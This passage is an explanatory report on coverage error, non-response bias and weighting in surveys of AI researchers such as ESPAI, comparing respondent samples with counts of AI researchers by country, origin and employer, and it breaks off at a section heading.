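# Geographic and institutional skew in surveys of AI researchers, and their use in global assessments of AI risk

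## Survey samples and the people they are meant to represent

Surveys of AI researchers ask people who work on artificial intelligence when they expect particular advances and how dangerous they think the technology could become. Nobody can measure these things directly, so journalists and officials often quote the answers as the opinion of the field. In early January 2024, for example, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American recounted in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The figure came from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Half of the respondents had put the probability of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. But the respondents were only the 2,778 people who had published at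 one of six venues in 2022, had a working email address and chose to reply.

### How a field shrinks to a sample

The target population of a survey is the group its results are meant to describe, in this case all AI researchers in the world. Nobody has a list of them, so a survey team invites people from a substitute list, called the sampling frame. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues built a frame of about 21,800 people who had published papers at five conferences or in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work, which left 18,459. They received 2,778 responses and report a response rate of 15%, based on the working addresses. This rate counts every response, including the roughly 5% that the survey software did not mark as finished. As a share of the original names, the rate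 is 13%.

Any of these steps can exclude a whole group. The list omits researchers who publish elsewhere or who publish nothing, perhaps because their employer keeps its methods secret. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the sampling frame still excluded FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI and ethics. The email step probably loses more students than professors, since university addresses often stop working after graduation. Others receive the invitation but do not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he disliked their slant towards existential risk. Mitchell ignored the invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking for work, and guessed that busy and senior researchers would be missing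 from the results. She seems to have been right, since Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that researchers whose work had been cited 1,000 times or more responded at only 69% of the overall rate. The $50 reward also differed between countries, because in some the payment service allowed only a charitable donation.

Losing respondents biases a survey's results only if those lost tend to hold different opinions from those who remain. ESPAI's organisers show most questions to a randomly chosen 5 to 50% of respondents, as the lead author explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. The smaller group gives a less precise answer, but it differs from the rest only by chance.

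### Coverage error, non-response bias and weighting

Coverage error arises when people missing from the sampling frame differ from those on it. Non-response bias arises when invited people who do not answer differ from those who do. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Survey Coverage* (1990) counts non-response as a kind of coverage error. Eckman and Kreuter's *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* treats the two as distinct but acknowledges that they overlap in practice. For example, a man over 65 who does not want to take part in a telephone survey of pensioners may find it easier to say that he is too young. ESPAI's dead email addresses are also a borderline case, because the researchers were on the list of names but never received an invitation.

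A sampling frame can also include people who do not belong in it, such as a biologist who once helped with a machine-learning paper. Frames also become outdated. The textbook chapter *Total Survey Error framework* gives the example of a firm whose old staff list of ten includes two people who have left and omits two who have joined. Average pay is 1,515 for the people on the list, but 1,475 for the current staff.

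A hypothetical population helps distinguish the different errors. Suppose the world has 1,000 AI researchers, and a survey team wants their average estimate of the probability of some disaster. The team's sampling frame consists of people who publish.

| Group | People | On the frame | Average estimate | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 400 | Yes | 8% | 80 |
| Company researchers who publish | 200 | Yes | 14% | 20 |
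| Company researchers who do not publish | 400 | No | 20% | 0 |

The true average for all 1,000 people is 14%. The 600 on the frame average 10%, so the coverage error is minus 4 percentage points. University researchers reply at twice the rate of company researchers, and the 100 people who answer average 9.2%, which adds a non-response bias of minus 0.8 points.

Weighting means counting some answers more than others to match the sample's make-up to that of a known population. University researchers are two thirds of the frame but 80% of the replies, so the team counts each of their answers as 0.83 of an answer and each company answer as 1.67. This returns the average to 10% and removes the non-response bias, assuming that the company researchers who replied think like those who did not. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, meaning the size of an unweighted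 sample that would be equally precise, falls from 100 to 90.

The coverage error remains. If the team knows that 60% of all researchers work for companies, it can weight to that figure instead, which raises the average to 11.6%. The average stays below 14% because the method uses company researchers who publish to represent those who don't, and the two groups disagree in this population. The weighting also reduces the effective sample size to 50.

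### The formula, and why more answers do not help

For an average, the coverage error is

coverage error = W × (A − B)

where W is the share of the target population missing from the frame, A the average among people on the frame and B the average among people off it. The derivation takes one line. The true average is (1 − W) × A + W × B, and subtracting that from A leaves W × (A − B). In the invented case this gives 0.4 × (10 − 20), or minus 4 points. If the missing people think like everyone else, their absence costs nothing, however many they are. A small missing group with very different views may matter a good deal.

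Ferreira and Goyeneche (2026), in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample*, apply the formula to Uruguay's 2023 census, which missed an estimated 10.3% of the population. In Montevideo the census missed about 18% of people in the poorest stratum and 3% in the richest, so the population it counted was older and better off than the real one. They also give a version for non-response, in which the bias depends on how much a person's likelihood of being counted rises or falls with the quantity being measured. A low response rate, such as 15%, therefore does not in itself bias a survey, and even a 60% rate can mislead if people's willingness to reply is related to their answers.

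The formula for coverage error does not include sample size, so surveying more people from the same frame does not reduce the error. If all 600 people on the hypothetical frame had replied, the result would have been 10%, which is wrong despite its very narrow margin of error. Even a census, which tries to reach everybody, has coverage error.

The best-documented demonstration comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, because official records of vaccinations gave a true value to check against. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of American adults. A survey that recruited through Facebook drew about 250,000 responses a week and by May 2021 overestimated first-dose vaccination by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses a wave, was 14 points too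 high. A panel of about 1,000 people, which the polling firm Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of home addresses, came close to the truth. They split the error of any such survey into three factors:

error = correlation between responding and the answer × √((N − n) / n) × spread of opinion

with N the size of the population and n the number of responses. At first sight a larger n should help. But adding people from the same defective frame strengthens the correlation too. In the invented population, random samples of 60 and of 600 from the frame both miss by 4 points on average, because the middle factor shrinks and the correlation grows to match. If individual estimates there have a standard deviation of 15 points, a truly random sample of just 14 researchers would typically land as close to the truth as those 600. For the Facebook survey in April 2021, Bradley and colleagues put the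 equivalent random sample at fewer than 10 people.

The same comparison shows that weighting does not always correct a survey's error. The Facebook survey's weights ignored education and race, which explains part of its error. Household Pulse weighted on both and matched the population on education, but its estimate was still off by 14 percentage points.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the designers of one of the criticised surveys, agreed that big surveys do not solve every problem. But it denied that any single number can sum up a survey's fitness for every purpose, and objected that the framework leaves out errors other than sampling biases. The objection also applies to AI surveys, because better recruitment would not remove differences caused by question wording. When Grace and colleagues asked in two ways how soon machines would outdo humans at every task, the forecast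 for a 50% chance was 17 years away under one wording and 34 under the other.

There is also no official record of what all AI researchers think, like the one that made the vaccine comparison possible, so nobody can look up B in the formula. Without any information about the missing people, we can calculate only a range for the true average. If 40% of the population is off the frame and the average on it is 10%, the true average could be anywhere from 6%, if every missing researcher answered zero, to 46%, if every one answered 100%. Narrowing the range requires evidence about the missing groups. A median, which AI surveys often report, moves only if the missing people would fall unevenly on either side of it. Because respondents like round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median may stay the same until that imbalance is large, and then jump.

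### Where a researcher is from, and who pays the salary

Identifying which groups are missing requires sorting researchers into groups, and "region" can mean at least three things: where people work, where they come from or where they studied. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI talent, opens with the career of Kaiming He, who comes from China. He took a first degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate in Hong Kong, worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and now holds a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He would be classified as American by workplace but as Chinese by origin or education. Even when classifying by workplace, analysts would have to decide whether to assign his years in Beijing to China, where the office was, or to the United States, where Microsoft is based.

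The national makeup of AI researchers looks very different when they are counted by where they studied rather than where they work. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied 10,280 authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Nearly 60% had done their undergraduate study in China and 13% in the United States, according to 凤凰网. By place of work, the shares were 40.6% and 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. A survey sample that closely matches this population on one measure could therefore match it poorly on the other.

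Origin is the hardest of the three to observe, so researchers usually infer it from the country where a person earned their first degree. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, call that "a rough proxy for country of origin". It misclassifies people who go abroad for their first degree, so a Kenyan with a British bachelor's degree is counted as European.

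Confusing where researchers live and work with where they studied can invalidate an inference about survey bias. Grace and colleagues report that "people in Asia" were 84% as likely as the base rate to respond, and that respondents with an undergraduate education in Asia expected machines to outdo humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. The AI Impacts FAQ applies the 84% figure to people who did their undergraduate study in Asia, and the lead author concludes that an unbiased survey would show AI arriving sooner and being riskier. That inference works if both figures describe the same people. If the 84% figure describes people who live and work in Asia, it doesn't show how likely the many graduates of Asian universities in American laboratories are to respond.

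Researchers also need to be sorted by employer. Academic researchers work at universities and public institutes. "Industry" includes everyone at a company, from a bank's fraud-detection team to a chip designer. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, are a small part of industry. When Sheehan and Zhuang traced 87 Chinese-origin researchers who had stayed at US institutions, 41 worked for companies, and more than half of those were at seven technology giants, a group that includes Google but also Apple and Tesla. An industry sample might therefore include hundreds of people but hardly anyone who has trained a frontier model. People can also belong to two categories at once. He, for example, holds both the university post and one at Google DeepMind.

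### Two kinds of representation

A mandated global assessment of AI is a scientific report that governments have jointly commissioned to establish what experts know about AI. Its writers might want a figure for expert opinion because there is little direct evidence on the largest risks, and because governments will ask whether most researchers in the field share a worrying view or only a few prominent people hold it.

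International bodies that assess AI risk seek political representation, which gives every region a voice regardless of how many researchers it has. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the United Nations (2026) describes its own scientific panel on AI as experts "from every region". Statistical representation instead requires a sample to mirror the population, so a region with few researchers gets few places.

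A sample that represents the world's AI researchers in proportion to their numbers can include too few people from small regions to represent those regions well. If one of five regions has 60% of the researchers and another has 2%, a proportional sample of 1,000 contains 600 people from the large region and 20 from the small one. For a yes-or-no question, those 20 answers have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, so the survey can describe the field as a whole but provides very little information about the small region. A panel of 40 with equal seats for each region has eight members from each. It can include views from all five regions, but it represents researchers poorly because each researcher in the small region counts thirty times as much as one in the large region. Giving the survey's 20 answers more weight would not make the estimate for the small region more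 precise, because weighting adds no respondents.

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but they did not use the term consistently. The review also examined who had shaped the questions. Eleven of the 44 papers had no author from the countries under study, and 38 had sought no feedback from participants at the design stage. Even a sample that matches its population on every measure would not solve this problem, because participants would still answer only the questions other people chose.

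## Where AI researchers work: counts by country and employer

Analysts can tell whether a survey's sample is skewed only by comparing it with the real distribution of AI researchers. There is no full list of researchers, so they use substitutes such as papers, conference author lists and released models. China's share of the field ranges from 11% to nearly 60%, and the United States' share from 12% to 53%, depending on what they count.

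### Papers in English

The broadest count covers published papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, counts about 258,000 AI publications from 2024. Analysts used a program to identify them among the computer-science publications in OpenAlex, an open bibliographic database. They counted each paper once for each country where any author had an affiliation. China received 17.8% of the counts, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%.

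The largest category was "unknown", at 39.3% of papers, so China's true share could be anywhere from 18% to 57%, and the American share from 7% to 47%. If the unknown papers are distributed across countries like the rest, China has 29%, Europe 18%, and India and the United States about 12% each. That assumption is doubtful, because a paper's country may be unknown for reasons such as a non-standard institution name or an author with few earlier publications, and these are probably more common in some countries than in others.

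On the same assumption, South Asia and North America each produce about 13% of AI papers. Latin America and the Caribbean produce 2%, and sub-Saharan Africa 1%.

The count covers only English-language publications, so it probably understates China's share. It also misses papers from regional conferences that OpenAlex does not index, which matters most for places that already have few papers. Nor does it account for how often papers are cited. Indian institutions contributed to four of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, far below India's share of all papers. American institutions contributed to 46 of the 100 and Chinese institutions to 41, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021.

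### Authors at the main conferences

Survey teams usually start from a few selective conferences and rarely try to reach everyone who has written one of those 258,000 papers. The best known of these conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Their latest meetings accepted about 17,000 papers in total, equal to roughly 7% of a year's AI publications.

Chinese institutions are about as prominent as American ones, or more so, at major machine learning conferences. *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, from the conference statistics website Paper Copilot, lists 12,046 author entries for China and 9,058 for the United States. It has about five entries per paper, so it evidently counts authorships, and a person with three papers appears three times. Ma and Yang counted individual authors at the same conference and found a smaller Chinese lead. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*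 shows the two countries almost level, with 5,920 American entries and 5,521 Chinese ones.

The size of China's lead at ICLR depends on the source. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* has 11,395 entries for China and 5,251 for the United States. But it covers all 19,809 submissions, of which ICLR accepted 5,343, so the entries may include authors whose papers were not accepted. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) used the affiliations printed on accepted papers. Chinese institutions had about 40% of the affiliations on posters, the ordinary form of acceptance, and American institutions had about 30%. For oral presentations, which go to 4% of papers, American institutions had about 40% and Chinese institutions about 30%.

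AAAI, a broader and older AI conference, draws even more heavily on China. About 20,000 of the nearly 29,000 submissions to its 2026 meeting came from China, according to AAAI. Submissions are a poor guide to acceptances, but accepted papers also seem to skew toward China. The five most frequent affiliations in Paper Copilot's *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview* are all Chinese.

### How the counting rule changes the result

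Even for a single conference, the ranking of countries can depend on how analysts divide credit for joint papers. Suppose one paper has authors at three Chinese universities and one American university, and a second paper comes from an American university alone. If every institution gets a full point for each paper, China leads 3 to 2. If one point per paper is split equally among its institutions, the United States leads 1.25 to 0.75.

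The counting method also mattered for ICLR 2026. The computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy extracted the affiliations from more than 5,000 accepted papers and published a chart that spread widely on social media. It gave each institution a full point per paper, and among the top 50 institutions mainland China had about 44% and the United States about 32%. With Hong Kong's 7.7%, China had more than half. When Lopushanskyy split the credit for each paper, mainland China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%, as reported in South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Part of the drop may be due to coverage, since the chart included only the top 50 institutions while the split figures seem to cover the full dataset. That difference would lower both countries' shares, but it would not by itself explain why China's lead disappeared.

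Some affiliations are also hard to classify. Sallan (2026) notes in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* that many entries in Lopushanskyy's data read only "Department of Computer Science" or something similar and ended up under "Other". Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* also warns of missing or ambiguous affiliations.

People with two employers also complicate the counts. In *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS 2025 author with both university and company posts could contribute two affiliations to the data. The study took its NeurIPS data from authors' registrations on a reviewing platform but its ICLR data from the papers themselves, so differences between the two sets of results may not reflect differences between the conferences.

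### Are these "top Western venues"?

About two fifths of NeurIPS authors work at Chinese institutions. Among the eight countries with the most authorships at NeurIPS 2025, China, South Korea and Singapore accounted for 53% of the combined total. The conferences also move between countries. ICLR met in Kigali in 2023, Vienna in 2024, Singapore in 2025 and Rio de Janeiro in 2026, and ICML 2026 took place in Seoul.

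The complaint is stronger for Africa, Latin America and South Asia. None of the eight countries with the most authorships at NeurIPS 2025 or ICLR 2026 is in these regions. Australia came eighth at NeurIPS with 455 authorships, so no country in the three regions can have supplied as much as 2% of the total. Combining two counts gives a rough ceiling for the three regions together. If China and the United States supply 75% of NeurIPS authors, as Ma and Yang found, then on Paper Copilot's figures the next six countries supply about 18%, which leaves 7% for the rest of the world. That 7% also includes France, Japan, Switzerland and Israel, so the three regions probably supply a few per cent at most, whereas they (excluding North Africa) produce about 16% of the AI papers whose origin is known.

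Sallan's map of the countries behind ICLR 2025 papers shows a similar pattern, with Africa and South America largely blank. But the map covers only 504 of the 3,703 papers ICLR accepted that year, those then available in Scopus, a commercial database of publications. Some of the blank countries may have had papers among the rest.

*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün et al., 2025) sorts authors at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS from 2006 to 2025 by the income group of the country where they worked. It concludes that low- and middle-income countries have too few authors, and that the imbalance has grown in recent years. The World Bank's middle-income group includes China, whose share at these conferences has risen sharply. The worsening trend can therefore hold only for the poorer countries in the group, and a single figure for the Global South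 that includes China would obscure it.

Conferences publish attendance by country, but these counts depend on where the meeting is held. Brazil had the sixth-largest group of participants at ICLR 2026 in Rio, with 377 people, according to ICLR (2026), but it is not among the eight leading countries by authorship.

The geographic balance also shifts with seniority. *How international are international computing conferences?* (2026) compared where accepted papers came from with where members of programme committees, which decide what to accept, came from at conferences from 2020 to 2024. Asia's share of committee seats was 10 to 13 percentage points below its share of papers at OSDI, SoCC, ASPLOS and NSDI, while North America's share of seats was higher than its share of papers. These are computer systems conferences, and AI conferences may differ. Still, a survey team that picked experts by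 their standing in the field would probably get a more American list than one that invited every author.

### Origin, and people who publish little

China's lead is larger when researchers are counted by country of origin. The longest series comes from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, which followed the careers of NeurIPS authors and also judged origin by first degree. Its first round sampled 675 authors from 2019, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment. About a third of them came from China. By 2022 the share was almost half, against about 18% from the United States, according to a summary by OODA Loop. Ma and Yang's figure for 2025 is nearly 60%.

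The United States was still the leading place of work in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Researchers of American or Chinese origin made up 75% of the top tier at US institutions, up from 58% in 2019. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in 2022, and because the field is changing quickly, their sample should be compared with the field in that year, when China's share was smaller.

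Many people who work on AI never publish at these conferences, and counts that include them rank countries differently. The data company Zeki identifies "AI authors and inventors" from their research, datasets and models. For 2025, it counts 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, according to figures reproduced by Stanford HAI. India is second on this list but is not among the top eight countries at NeurIPS. The dataset excludes China, so it cannot be used to calculate countries' shares of the world total.

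interface's *Talent in talent out* instead uses professional profiles, from a database of 616 million workers. The think tank separates AI researchers and engineers from software and data specialists and from professionals who merely know how to use AI. The distinction is important because the last two groups could easily swamp the first. Profiles reach people who apply AI without writing papers, but they miss anyone who keeps no public profile.

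Among open-source AI projects that at least ten users had marked as favourites on the code-sharing site GitHub, 32% were American in 2025, 24% European, 11% Chinese and 5% Indian. Stanford HAI cautions that the Chinese figure is too low because many Chinese developers use domestic platforms such as Gitee.

Counts by country also depend on the field of study. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 1,145 authors in the United States who had worked on bias in AI systems, 241 in China and 64 in India. A survey of AI bias researchers should therefore include far more people in the United States than a survey of machine-learning authors in general, and criticising it for that alone would be unfair.

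### Who pays the researchers, and who builds the models

The breakdown by employer is almost the opposite for AI papers and AI models. Universities produced 68% of the 2024 AI papers with a known affiliation, government institutions 12% and companies 11%, according to Stanford HAI. Companies produced about a quarter of the papers in the United States and 18% in China, where government institutes produced a quarter.

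Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Universities produced one on their own, and most of the others were collaborations between companies and universities. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, which selects by hand models that advanced the state of the art, are widely cited or have historical importance. Three companies produced 42 of the 95 models: OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

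American institutions contributed to 50 of these models and Chinese institutions to 30. South Korea came third with five. For the same year, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) counts 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from elsewhere, with 91% from the private sector. Epoch AI keeps adding past models to its list, and Stanford HAI used the version of 12 February 2026. If the panel used a later version of the same list, that would explain its higher totals. The proportions are similar in both counts.

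Computing power is even more concentrated. The panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Few researchers in other countries can have trained a model at the largest scale, though they may know a great deal about AI.

A survey of published authors can reach the people who build these models only if their employers let them publish. Some employers clearly do, including Google, which was the most common affiliation at ICML 2025 and the third most common at NeurIPS 2025. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that the company's researchers presented over 130 papers at that conference, which accepted 6,552 (ICML, 2026). Google therefore contributed to about 2% of the papers, although it produced an eighth of the notable models in 2025. Many of its papers will have come from people who did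 not help train its largest models.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists many contributors on its technical papers. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced 356 authors across seven of these papers, the latest from April 2026, and found that over half had never held an affiliation outside China. Researchers could in principle use such author lists to survey model builders. A survey that drew its sample only from conference papers would miss any of the 356 who had not published at a conference.

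Other signs suggest that companies are disclosing less. Excluding papers written jointly with universities, companies produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only six in 2024. OpenAI released more notable models than any other organisation in 2025, yet it is not among the 15 organisations that Stanford HAI lists as leading contributors to the most-cited papers. Developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of some of their largest models.

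Company publication counts don't measure the share of frontier researchers who publish. OpenAI is smaller than Google, so it would be expected to produce fewer papers even if its staff published just as often. Calculating that share would require a headcount of the researchers at each company.

### How the shares change with the target population

The table lists four possible target populations and the proxy used to count each. Top-venue authors have two rows, one for where they work and one for where they earned their first degree. The paper shares exclude papers of unknown origin, and the model shares count each model equally, regardless of how many people built it.

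| Target population | Substitute | China | United States | Everywhere else | Of which Africa, Latin America and South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI authors | English-language AI papers, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 29% | 12% | 59% | 16%, without North Africa |
| Top-venue authors, by workplace | NeurIPS 2025 authors (Ma and Yang) | 41% | 34% | 25% | Under 7% |
| Top-venue authors, by first degree | NeurIPS 2025 authors (Ma and Yang) | Nearly 60% | 13% | About 27% | No figure |
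| Open-source AI developers | Popular GitHub projects, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 11% | 32% | 57% | At least 5% |
| Builders of frontier models | Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 32% | 53% | About 15% | None listed |

Suppose that 30% of a survey's respondents work in China, 45% in the United States and 1% in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Compared with NeurIPS authors, the sample has too few people in China, but its 1% in the three poorer regions may be close. Compared with all AI authors, its share in China is about right, but its US share is nearly four times what it should be, and its share in the three poorer regions should be 16 times as large. Compared with model builders, it has slightly too few people in the United States.

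The right comparison depends on what the survey is meant to find out. If governments want to know whether concern about AI is common across the field, they should compare the sample with all AI authors, most of whom are missing from a NeurIPS list. If they want forecasts from people who have seen the most capable systems before release, the relevant population works mostly at a few American and Chinese companies, and adding respondents from under-represented countries would not make the sample more representative of it. A survey that reports only its respondents' countries cannot show whether it reached this population, because an American respondent could be a doctoral student or the person in charge of training a frontier model.

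## Surveys of people who publish AI papers

Most large surveys of AI researchers recruit people who have published papers. The organisers choose some conferences or a database, find the authors' email addresses and write to them, so nobody has to judge who counts as an expert. The choice of papers still determines who can take part, and some authors are easier to reach or more willing to reply than others. The organisers of ESPAI invite people who have published at a few selective venues. A team at University College London (UCL) tried a much longer list, which should have included many researchers whom those venues miss.

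### How ESPAI recruits respondents

ESPAI had 352 respondents in 2016. In 2019 a different team, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, contacted 3,030 researchers, of whom 524 (17%) responded. Their list combined authors of 2018 papers at NeurIPS and ICML with people who had taken part in the 2016 survey. For the 2022 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues again surveyed authors from these two conferences but contacted only a random half of them, because they were sharing the addresses with another survey. They received 738 responses (17%).

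The 2023 survey's organizers wrote to every author they could reach and added four venues to NeurIPS and ICML: ICLR, AAAI, the general AI conference IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Even so, 58% of the people who opened the survey had published at NeurIPS, ICML or both. Authors from the new venues gave much the same forecasts. The survey's main forecast concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasts of the date by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible differed by about three months between the old and new venues.

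The survey team had no working email address for about 3,300 of the roughly 21,800 authors on the 2023 list, so those authors never received an invitation. Of the 2,778 people who responded, 2,650 reached the end of the survey. A further 492 opened it but answered nothing. Most people had only nine days to reply, from 15 to 24 October, and received four reminders during that period.

Before the main mailing, the team offered $50 to one 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Respondents could generally choose between a gift card and a donation to charity. The team mentioned in the invitation that people in some countries could only choose a donation, but Grace and colleagues do not name these countries. If $50 persuades people to take part, researchers in those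 countries had less reason to reply, and the survey probably lost some of them because of payment rules unrelated to their opinions.

The team also tried to hide the survey's subject. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, although it linked to earlier surveys and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations. In 2022 AI Impacts sent out invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. Before any reminders, the response rate was 8 to 9% for each combination of logos. The organisers acknowledge that this was not a careful experiment, because they were also changing other parts of the invitation.

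Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people devoted to the subject cannot make up most of the sample. They could still be over-represented, since nobody knows what share of the non-respondents would have given the same answer.

The 2024 survey was smaller than the 2023 one. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The response rate probably fell too. The organisers gave people who declined a link to explain why, and 12 out of "tens of thousands" used it, two of whom objected to the consequences they expected from such research. If the team sent at least 20,000 invitations, the response rate was less than 8%, about half the 2023 rate.

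### Who replied in 2023

To check for non-response bias, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They used public information to guess each person's gender, region, type of employer, number of citations and the year they started a doctorate. The biggest difference was in employment. Industry workers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common.

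The 69% for authors with 1,000 or more citations and the 84% for people in Asia are response rates relative to the average for everyone invited, unlike the figure for industry. A comparison with non-respondents would give similar figures, because non-respondents make up 85% of the people invited. Relative to the average response rate, the figure for industry is about 65%. So roughly 10% of industry researchers replied, about the same as for highly cited authors, compared with 13% of people in Asia and 15% overall.

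Industry workers, women and highly cited authors all responded at only 65 to 70% of the average rate, so the statement in the paper's abstract that "most groups responded at similar rates" is generous. The team also weighted every respondent equally when it averaged the forecasts, so the published results underrepresent industry researchers.

Chance might explain the gap for Asia, but the gap for industry is too large. If 35% of non-respondents were in Asia, the 84% figure would mean that about 29% of respondents were. With samples of this size, that difference of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points. If 28% of non-respondents worked in industry, the difference would be about 11 points, with a margin of error of 5.

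It is also unclear whether the 84% describes people who live in Asia, as the paper's phrase "in Asia" suggests, or the very different group of people who did their undergraduate study there, as AI Impacts says in its FAQ.

### Where respondents studied and where they live

Grace and colleagues published the region of undergraduate study for 1,609 of the people who answered the HLMI question. Of these, 624 studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. The survey software assigned questions at random, so the whole sample should have a similar make-up.

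The largest group, 39%, studied in Asia. On this measure, the survey is not simply Western, although Europe and North America together account for 57%. The rest of the world, including all of Africa and Latin America, accounts for just over 4%. The paper reports continents rather than countries, so readers cannot tell how many of the 624 people who studied in Asia did so in China, India, Japan or Iran.

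Yet 39% is probably too low. By MacroPolo's count, almost half of the authors at NeurIPS in 2022 had taken their first degree in China alone, and the ESPAI list came from that year's papers. Even if people who studied in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, 39% of respondents would correspond to only 46% of those invited. That is no more than China's share in MacroPolo's count, although it should also include India, South Korea and the rest of the continent. Some of the difference may come from the other five venues or from people who skipped the question about their degree. But more Asian-educated authors may also be missing from the survey than the 84% implies, for instance because the team could not find working addresses for them.

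The best evidence on where such authors live comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey on whether AI systems could have feelings and perceptions of their own. The survey reused the sampling frame of ESPAI 2023, which was people who had published at the same six venues in 2022. In May 2024 the researchers emailed a random 10,550 of them, and 9,407 received the email. The final sample is the 582 people (6.2% of those who received the email) who completed at least the first question.

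Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents where they came from and where they lived. The table shows their answers alongside ESPAI's figures for where its respondents did their undergraduate study.

| Region | ESPAI 2023, by undergraduate study | Dreksler and colleagues, by origin | Dreksler and colleagues, by residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 39% | 49.3% | 18.1% |
| Europe | 31% | 32.9% | 33% |
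| North America | 26% | 15.2% | 45.2% |
| Elsewhere | 4% | 2.6% | 3.7% |

Half of the sample (265 people) came from Asia, but fewer than a fifth (98) lived there, so at least 167 of those from Asia had moved away. Three times as many respondents lived in North America as came from there. Critics who call such samples Western are right that respondents mostly live and work in the West, though defenders are also right that many come from Asia.

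By the same figures, the 84% applies to perhaps a fifth of ESPAI's respondents if "in Asia" means people who live there, but to two fifths if it means people who studied there. In the first case, correcting for it would change little.

Almost none of the respondents lived in poorer regions. Five lived in South America (0.9%), one in Africa (0.2%) and one in the Caribbean. One respondent is too few to draw conclusions about African researchers, and weighting that person's answers can't correct the shortage.

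The sample of Dreksler and colleagues was also young and academic. About two thirds were 35 or younger, and 42% of those who gave an academic rank were doctoral students. Academic institutions employed 78%, industry 17.5% and government 2.8%. If industry researchers were as reluctant to reply as they were in 2023, they would make up about 27% of the list. The 94 people from industry included many research scientists, but the published figures do not separate frontier AI companies from other firms. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that a future study focus on researchers who develop frontier systems.

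The team gave most respondents a $50 gift voucher but paid those in China and Israel through a money-transfer service, presumably because the vouchers did not work there. It is hard to tell whether this brought in more people from China, because the published table groups all of Asia together.

Authors at these conferences may be growing tired of surveys. The response rate was 17% in both 2019 and 2022, 15% in 2023 and 6% for Dreksler and colleagues in 2024, even though the last two surveys both offered $50. Length may explain part of the last drop, since the 2024 questionnaire took a median of 30 minutes and ESPAI's took about 16. The email addresses were also older. In October 2023, 8% of ESPAI's emails failed, and 11% failed when Dreksler and colleagues wrote to authors from the same publication year seven months later.

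### A longer list of authors

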